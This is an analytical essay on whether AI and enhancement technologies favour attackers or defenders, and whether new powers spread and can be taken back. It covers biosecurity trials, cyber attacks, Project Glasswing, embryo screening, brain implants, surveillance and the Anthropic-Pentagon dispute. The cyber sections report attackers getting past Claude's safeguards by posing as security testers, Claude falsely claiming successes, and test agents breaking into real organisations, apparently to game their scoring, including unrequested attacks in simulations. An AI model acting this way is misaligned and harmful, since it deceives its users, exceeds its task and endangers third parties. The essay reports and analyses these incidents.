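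The number of people willing to attack also differs between fields. Bostrom notes that people hack computers for money, for politics or out of curiosity, and that far fewer would use a nuclear weapon. Because many people are already willing to attack computers, a lot depends on whether better tools help attackers or defenders more. In biology, few people have the skill that the worst attacks would require, and few would want to carry them out.

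### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. No government could have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the materials, and sooner or later people would have started destroying cities.

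Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious collective problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

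Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

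Like Harris, Bostrom doubts that making malice rarer would help much. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive the next weapon will be, and it might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed to cause it falls between the old total and the new one.

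He concludes that only two changes would give general protection: policing good enough to stop almost any individual from preparing an attack, and a world authority able to make every state cooperate. As an example of such policing, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone has to wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send everything to AI systems, which alert officers to anything suspicious. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output. It would need to cover the whole world, because a country that refused to take part could shelter the one attacker who mattered.

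This remedy could produce the kind of power that the previous sections warned about, as Bostrom acknowledges. Universal surveillance could protect a despotic government from rebellion, and if a bad ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might end for good. In the formula for weighing measures, his remedy lowers x, the chance of an attack that kills everyone, and raises h, the chance of human takeover. He claims only that the risk of devastation is one reason to favour the remedy, not that the remedy is good overall.

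Bostrom suggests building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a dangerous discovery might give governments only days or hours to react. Building it carefully in calm times might also keep governments from building a worse one in a panic. Requiring several independent parties to approve its use could make abuse harder. But leaders could ignore that rule, and taking over a complete surveillance network would be much easier for them than building one.

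In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming steadily more destructive. Many people say that guns, germs and hacking are making them so, but he has yet to see a data series that shows this for any such harm. He also warns against designing policy around very unlikely extreme cases. His first point is a good reason not to start with the freedom tag, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a single discovery could do the damage without any trend beforehand.

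Measures cheaper than worldwide surveillance would concentrate much less power. Bostrom mentions background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines. He says such measures cover only some of the dangers, perhaps temporarily. Given how uncertain the hypothesis is, they seem a better place to begin.

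### What happens when both sides invest more

Defence might also improve as fast as attack. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask who gains if attackers and defenders increase their investments in the same proportion. They write the attacker's expected success as E[S] = F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's.

One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is

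E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of flaws the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days if each side finds two flaws, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten.

So greater investment first helps the attacker and later the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasions, which they illustrate with a border wall. An attacker can go around a partial wall, as Germany went around France's Maginot Line in the Second World War, but not around a complete one.

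Two of the software model's assumptions favor the defender. No new flaws appear while the two sides search, and a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. If each side finds eight of the ten flaws but a hospital has installed only half of the repairs, the attacker can expect 4.8 usable flaws instead of 1.6. But if AI tools tend to find the same flaws whoever runs them, the defender does better than the model predicts.

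Missile defence probably doesn't improve with scale. If a ship has two interceptors for each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through on average. If both sides double their missiles, the damage doubles, because five missiles get through out of twenty instead of 2.5 out of ten. The ship also can't simply surround itself with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

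Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Clean air in every building, which advocates of defensive acceleration recommend, would be something like a finished wall. A vaccine against one virus is more like an interceptor, since an attacker could make a different virus. Benson-Tilsen argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. If so, greater intelligence might also help defenders more than attackers, but defenders would still have to build and install what they invented.

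A shift in advantage from defence to attack doesn't always harm states. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for big armies and any wars are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. This result offers little reassurance about members of the apocalyptic residual, because no army can deter them.

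### Trials in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could be misused. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

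The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the ordinary internet and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more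 than two and a half.

The trial was much less informative than its size suggests because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virus-makers, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

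Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Since the trial, models have improved and people have had more practice using them. The participants had only four hours of training with AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for it to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the trial may have been too easy in one respect, because participants got a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

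They attributed the poor results partly to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing something or watching it done. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reanalysed the participants' conversations with AI in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They found that the AI's advice was often wrong, which they reported as another cause, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Better models can therefore remove that obstacle, but they may do much less for people who lack tacit knowledge.

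AI already helps novices a great deal with work done on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the study had 57 participants. It also reports that two trials from 2024 found no significant uplift, one comparing 15 teams and the other testing 30 experts with Claude 3. The tasks differ too much to show how quickly uplift is growing, but the early null results are now a poor guide to how much AI helps with work on a computer.

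The novice trial provides even less evidence about experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than beginners because they ask better questions and notice bad answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with failed experiments.

A recent benchmark, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), supports this. It gave AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Giving such a hint usually takes an expert.

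Anthropic's own assessment also suggests that AI helps skilled users most. In its June 2026 system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's judgement of its own product, but it fits the evidence better than the claim that AI doesn't help or the claim that anyone can now make such weapons.

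Well-resourced actors are mostly states and large organisations. They are far fewer than lone fanatics, and governments can threaten them with retaliation. But they already have laboratories and staff, so they need less help from AI to do enormous damage. If they get most of the uplift from AI, watching every citizen would miss much of the danger, and inspecting state programmes would matter more.

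Comparing each new model with an existing one can also hide growing uplift. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether novices writing a plan for making a dangerous virus get more help from the company's Beam model than from Kimi K3, an existing model. This is a sensible way to decide whether to release Beam, since an attacker could use Kimi K3 anyway. But if ten successive models each gave 10% more help than the one before, every release would look fairly harmless, even though together they would multiply the help by 2.6. The trial tested only written plans, but Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

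### Attacks on software

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model in cyber attacks on about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes claimed successes it hadn't achieved, so the attackers still had to check its work.

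The spies got around Claude's restrictions partly by pretending to be security testers. This is hard to prevent because real testers ask for much the same help.

The state-sponsored group already had the will to attack, and presumably had skilled hackers too. AI mainly saved them labour, which let the same number of people attack more targets. This is similar to a plotter needing fewer accomplices for a coup. A lone criminal might instead gain skills that previously took years to learn.

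The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks and could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Defenders can use the same abilities. In the Institute's May results, the newest models performed above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, whether stronger tools help attackers or defenders more depends on how close defenders are to finding all the flaws. They cite research indicating that attackers and defenders had rarely found the same flaws, as one would expect if both had found only a small share. If the share is still small, stronger tools will help attackers for a while. AI could also introduce new flaws by writing more software, and defenders would have to find these faster than they appeared.

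### Giving defenders a head start

Giving defenders the best tools first can shorten the period that favours attackers. Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected companies that run important systems or write widely used software use the model for defensive work. They included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud division and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

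Suppose both sides in the ten-flaw example have found four flaws, so the attacker can expect 2.4 zero-days. If early access lets the defender find eight while the attacker still finds four, the expected number falls to 0.8. This benefit can outlast the head start because repaired flaws stay closed.

Large companies are a reasonable place to begin, since one repair by Apple can protect everyone who installs the update. But counting the flaws that Glasswing finds would overstate its protection, because companies still have to write each repair and users have to install it. Anthropic said that defending the world's systems might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months.

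OpenAI has also restricted the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which in September 2026 became the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and relax some of the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

OpenAI says Astra leads the field in cyber security. If so, Anthropic's lead over its competitors lasted about six months at most. The defenders' lead over criminals could last longer, because OpenAI also restricts access. It would end if someone stole a comparable model, published one openly or found a reliable way round the restrictions. Anthropic expects the repairs to take years, so many will probably be made after the defenders' lead has ended.

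Early access also gives AI companies a new kind of power. Anthropic decided which organisations were important enough to protect and trustworthy enough to receive Mythos, which could also be used to attack others. Governments that can't secure their networks without such a tool will depend on the company that controls it, and anyone planning a coup would have a good reason to infiltrate that company. Early access still seems better than releasing Mythos to everyone at once, which would have helped attackers immediately, before defenders could make repairs. Several governments or independent bodies could help decide who receives early access.

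### Attacks that no person ordered

Some of the most alarming cyber incidents of 2026 had no human attacker. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

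The UK AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in a simulation. It gave a pre-release version of Astra a task with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

These incidents show that AI can break into real companies, which is relevant to what a criminal could do with it. But they don't show that more people are able or willing to attack. Neither checking customers' identities nor giving trusted defenders early access would have stopped agents inside the developers' own tests. In the formula for weighing measures, the agents' behaviour matters mostly for the chance of AI takeover. Counting it as human misuse would make restrictions on users look more effective than they are.

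### Findings that would settle the question

In biology, the most useful evidence would come from a laboratory trial with current models that compared novices, novices thoroughly trained to use AI, and working scientists from neighbouring fields. It would need more participants than the trial by Hong and colleagues, or tasks that more people could finish. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A large gain among novices would mean that lack of ability was becoming weaker protection. If only the scientists gained, checks on laboratories and state programmes would deserve more attention than limits on the public.

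A laboratory trial can't measure people's will to attack, but police and intelligence records of failed plots could show how often the plotters lost interest, got caught or couldn't make a weapon work. If most plots failed for lack of skill, uplift is more dangerous than the small number of past attacks suggests. Records covering several decades could also supply the data series that Hanson asks for.

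In cyber security, researchers could estimate how many flaws a program has by running two strong tools on it separately and counting the flaws that both find. If each tool found 100 flaws and 80 were the same, the program would have about 125 in total, and defenders would be close to finding them all. If only five were the same, the total would be about 2,000, and better tools would probably help attackers for some time. This method assumes that the tools search independently, but similar AI systems might find the same flaws because they work in similar ways.

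Defenders also need to know how long owners take to install repairs and how quickly attackers exploit the flaws. Wider access to these tools would probably help defenders more than attackers if most hospitals and water companies installed repairs before attackers could use the flaws. If attackers were usually faster, giving a few large companies early access would leave many of the most vulnerable systems exposed.

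## Whether the added power spreads and can be taken back

Optimists about human empowerment expect new abilities to reach most people before anyone can turn an early advantage into lasting rule. They also expect voters, courts and rivals to correct abuses. There is now some evidence on both expectations. AI models reach the public fairly quickly, but enhancement has reached very few people. Several limits on companies and governments came under pressure in 2026.

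### How far the public's AI is behind

The lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, which people can use only on the developer's terms, is a rough measure of how fast AI spreads. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, puts the lag at an average of three months until October 2025 and at four months since January 2026. Both figures come from an index that combines many tests. The recent gap is 8 points on that index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

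Another index gives a similar lag, but a lag in months doesn't measure the gap in scores between the best open and closed models. In June 2026, the analyst yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

Open models have also become useful for paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the DeepSeek model that drew wide attention in January 2025. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

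The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Developers also restrict some of their most capable models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Astra. Google limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced in September 2026. If the lag stays the same, open-weight models will match a restricted model's hacking ability about half a year after it appears. That should reassure people who fear a monopoly, but it gives defenders much less time than the years Anthropic expects repairs to take.

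Older AI abilities also become cheap. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Citizens can now afford help that nobody could buy a few years ago, but government ministries benefit from the same fall in prices.

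How much a four-month lag matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Four months is short compared with the time between elections, but if the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, open-weight models would manage tasks only half as long as the best closed models could. The four-month figure also leaves out models that companies haven't released. A developer that used a new model privately for three months would be about seven months ahead of the open-weight models, which is the kind of exclusive access that Forethought's report on coups warns about.

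The supply of open models could also stop. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both come from Chinese companies, which could decide to keep their best models to themselves, or their government could order them to.

### Embryo screening for those who can pay

Enhancement has spread much less than AI. Embryo screening can cost as much as $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF, according to Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Some options are cheaper. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes a woman who paid the New York company Nucleus Genomics about $10,000. Even so, most Americans can't afford the technology, according to Live Science (2026). One cycle of IVF costs tens of thousands of dollars, and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, doesn't cover it.

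By May 2026, the screening companies said they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and had helped create dozens or possibly hundreds of babies. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year.

The clients whom Michigan Public describes cared mostly about disease. A tax accountant and a nurse practitioner in Las Vegas wanted to avoid passing on his type 1 diabetes. A Canadian client mainly wanted to lower the risk of Alzheimer's, though he and his wife also wanted the smartest children possible. These clients don't much resemble the defiant early users Benson-Tilsen worries about, though people who agree to talk to journalists may not be typical.

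American law leaves the choice largely to clinics and parents. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that embryo screening of this kind "should not be used clinically at this time", but that is only advice. A fertility doctor who offers Nucleus's test told CBS News that most patients who hear about it want it. Britain lets clinics test embryos only for serious medical conditions.

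The benefit the parents are paying for is uncertain. In September 2026 Nucleus announced a new intelligence score and advertised a difference of 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead of an average one would add about 7 points with ten embryos, or about 5 with five. Those gains are at least double what Karavani, Zuk and colleagues estimated in 2019.

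The 7-point gain follows from the accuracy Nucleus claims. The company says its score accounts for about 19% of the differences in cognitive ability between siblings, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. If siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, choosing the best of ten embryos should add 1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6, or about 7 points. But The Infinitesimal gave a figure of 14% for all the measured variants together, and no score built from them should exceed that, so 19% looks too high. Nucleus adjusted its figure for the imperfect reliability of the test it used, which may explain part of the difference.

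A week before the announcement, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

Even if a government paid for everyone's screening, some families could benefit more than others. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* warns that most of the research has used people of Western European ancestry, so the predictions may not hold for others. Nucleus also tested its new score on siblings of European ancestry.

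A few hundred children with an uncertain advantage of a few points won't form a ruling class. But the equal access that Benson-Tilsen hopes for hasn't begun, and families who can pay already have a head start.

### Brain implants for patients

Nobody sells a brain implant that makes healthy people more intelligent. Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, had 21 trial participants worldwide in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). They are paralysed people who use the implant to control a computer, a phone or a robotic arm. By the company's figures, several can send information about as fast as an able-bodied person using a mouse. Neuralink runs trials in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, but no health authority had approved any of its devices as of 30 October 2026. *How Much Does Neuralink Cost in 2026?* (Hale, 2026) points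 out that the implant has no price yet and that participants pay nothing.

China went further on 13 March 2026, when its medical regulator approved NEO, an implant that helps people with spinal injuries move their hands. *In a First, China Approves Brain Implant for Commercial Use* (Isaacs-Thomas, 2026) reports that users must be between 18 and 60 and partly paralysed by a neck injury. MERICS's *China’s swift moves on brain-computer interfaces challenge Europe and the US* reports that NEO had already helped 32 patients.

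The state's insurance system assigned NEO a code within 48 hours of the approval, according to Conventus Law's *China Clears World’s First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use*. That is a step toward insurance coverage, so access to NEO will probably depend more on medical need, and less on wealth, than access to embryo screening does. That might not be true of an implant for healthy people, which insurers would have much less reason to cover.

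Government support could also leave users dependent on a few suppliers, since China wants to develop two or three globally influential implant companies by 2030.

### Facial recognition and protest

Powers that reach governments first can make it harder for people to object. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied this in China by combining records of local unrest with data on AI companies and what the authorities bought from them. According to ScienceBlog, the data included 9,267 instances of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

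Beraja and colleagues found that authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. Showing that these purchases reduced later protest was harder, because a place that has just had a protest may become quieter anyway, for example after the police arrest the leaders. So they looked at weather that makes protests more likely, which the police can't control. Such weather led to less unrest where the authorities had already bought more facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

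The companies that won these contracts then produced more new technology for both the government and commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI innovation entrenches the regime, and that the regime's spending on political control leads to more innovation. MIT Economics' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes this as a cycle.

The event data come from news reports, so they miss unreported protests. Fewer protests also don't show that people were happier with their government. But using the weather makes the result much more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison, and the technology studied was far less capable than today's AI.

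The finding gives reason to doubt that popular pressure will correct abuses. Fear of revolt can make even an autocrat look after his people, as in Oman. Facial recognition appears to reduce that fear, and a government that the technology protects from revolt has little reason to give it up, even if people demand it.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later study by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import this technology from China, especially in years of unrest. So the technology spreads, but often to other governments rather than to the people they watch.

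### Promises that companies can withdraw

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause AI development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under its new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had written the pledge and could change it without anyone else's consent. One reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But rivals are usually close when companies are most tempted to take risks, so the new policy is weakest when people most need its protection.

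An agreement among competitors could reduce this problem, because a company that kept its word wouldn't fall behind the others. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. That person might restrain a company but, as his appointee, would be badly placed to restrain the president.

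### Laws with inspectors

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. Developers can't rewrite these rules when a competitor catches up. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself instead of relying on the developer's claims about what it can do, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

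However, the Act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does little about the armies and intelligence services that would matter most in a coup. Legislators can also postpone rules. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028.

Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but also to lobby for weaker rules, and they will probably release several generations of models before the first audit. The audits will still be harder to abandon than Anthropic's pledge, because companies would have to persuade a legislature first.

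### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

A dispute over military use tested whether a company's limits can bind a government. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025, and in September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

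On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. Its new policy, which dropped the pledge to pause, took effect on the day of Hegseth's demand, so within one week the company abandoned one limit and accepted serious consequences to keep two others. It may have treated them differently because a pause would have weakened it against every competitor, while refusing the Pentagon mainly endangered its military business.

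In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck one down. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person".

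The majority in Washington had no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well, but decided that its motives didn't matter under this law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law was meant to address.

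This reasoning could weaken some of the safeguards against coups. According to Mondaq, the majority saw a risk in how Anthropic trained Claude, even if the company couldn't access the model after delivering it. If so, the Pentagon could exclude an AI system because its developer had trained it to refuse certain orders. A system that refused only illegal orders would fit better with a demand for "all lawful uses", but the Pentagon might still object to a private company deciding what was illegal.

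The case was still open in November 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

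Whatever the court decides, Anthropic's limits apply only to Claude. The Pentagon can buy AI from a company that doesn't insist on them, and in January Hegseth told it to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Davidson recommends having several suppliers to protect an army against a single corrupted system, but then no single supplier can make the army accept a restriction. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had a much harder choice. A federal law would be more reliable still, because it would apply whichever company supplied the AI.

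The courts corrected part of what Judge Lin considered an abuse, but they took nearly six months, about as long as the Pentagon had allowed for removing Claude. That may be fast enough when a company stands to lose contracts, but it would be far too slow if a president were using AI to take control of the army.

### Permissions that expire and abilities that don't

In all these disputes, someone had to act to limit or recover power. Anthropic had to sue, and the European Commission has to investigate before it can fine anyone. With an expiry date, whoever holds the power has to persuade others to renew it or lose it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the US National Security Agency had once used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in March 2020 because Congress couldn't agree on a renewal. Congress had renewed it several times before, so an expiry date creates a chance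 to end a power but doesn't guarantee that it will end.

China's rules for implants work similarly. NEO's approval lasts five years, and its maker must apply for renewal at least six months before it expires. The maker must also monitor for harm and be able to recall devices. But if the approval expired, people who already had the implant would still have it.

Some of the new abilities are even harder to take back. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once other people have copied it, and a child keeps whatever advantage embryo selection provided. An expiry date can stop further releases or treatments, but it can't undo earlier ones. Expiry dates work much better for powers that someone has to keep exercising, such as licensing data centres or running a surveillance network.

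Even then, ending the permission works only if somebody obeys. Judge Lin's order restrains the Pentagon because its officials still follow court orders, but AI that obeyed only the defence secretary would not follow them.
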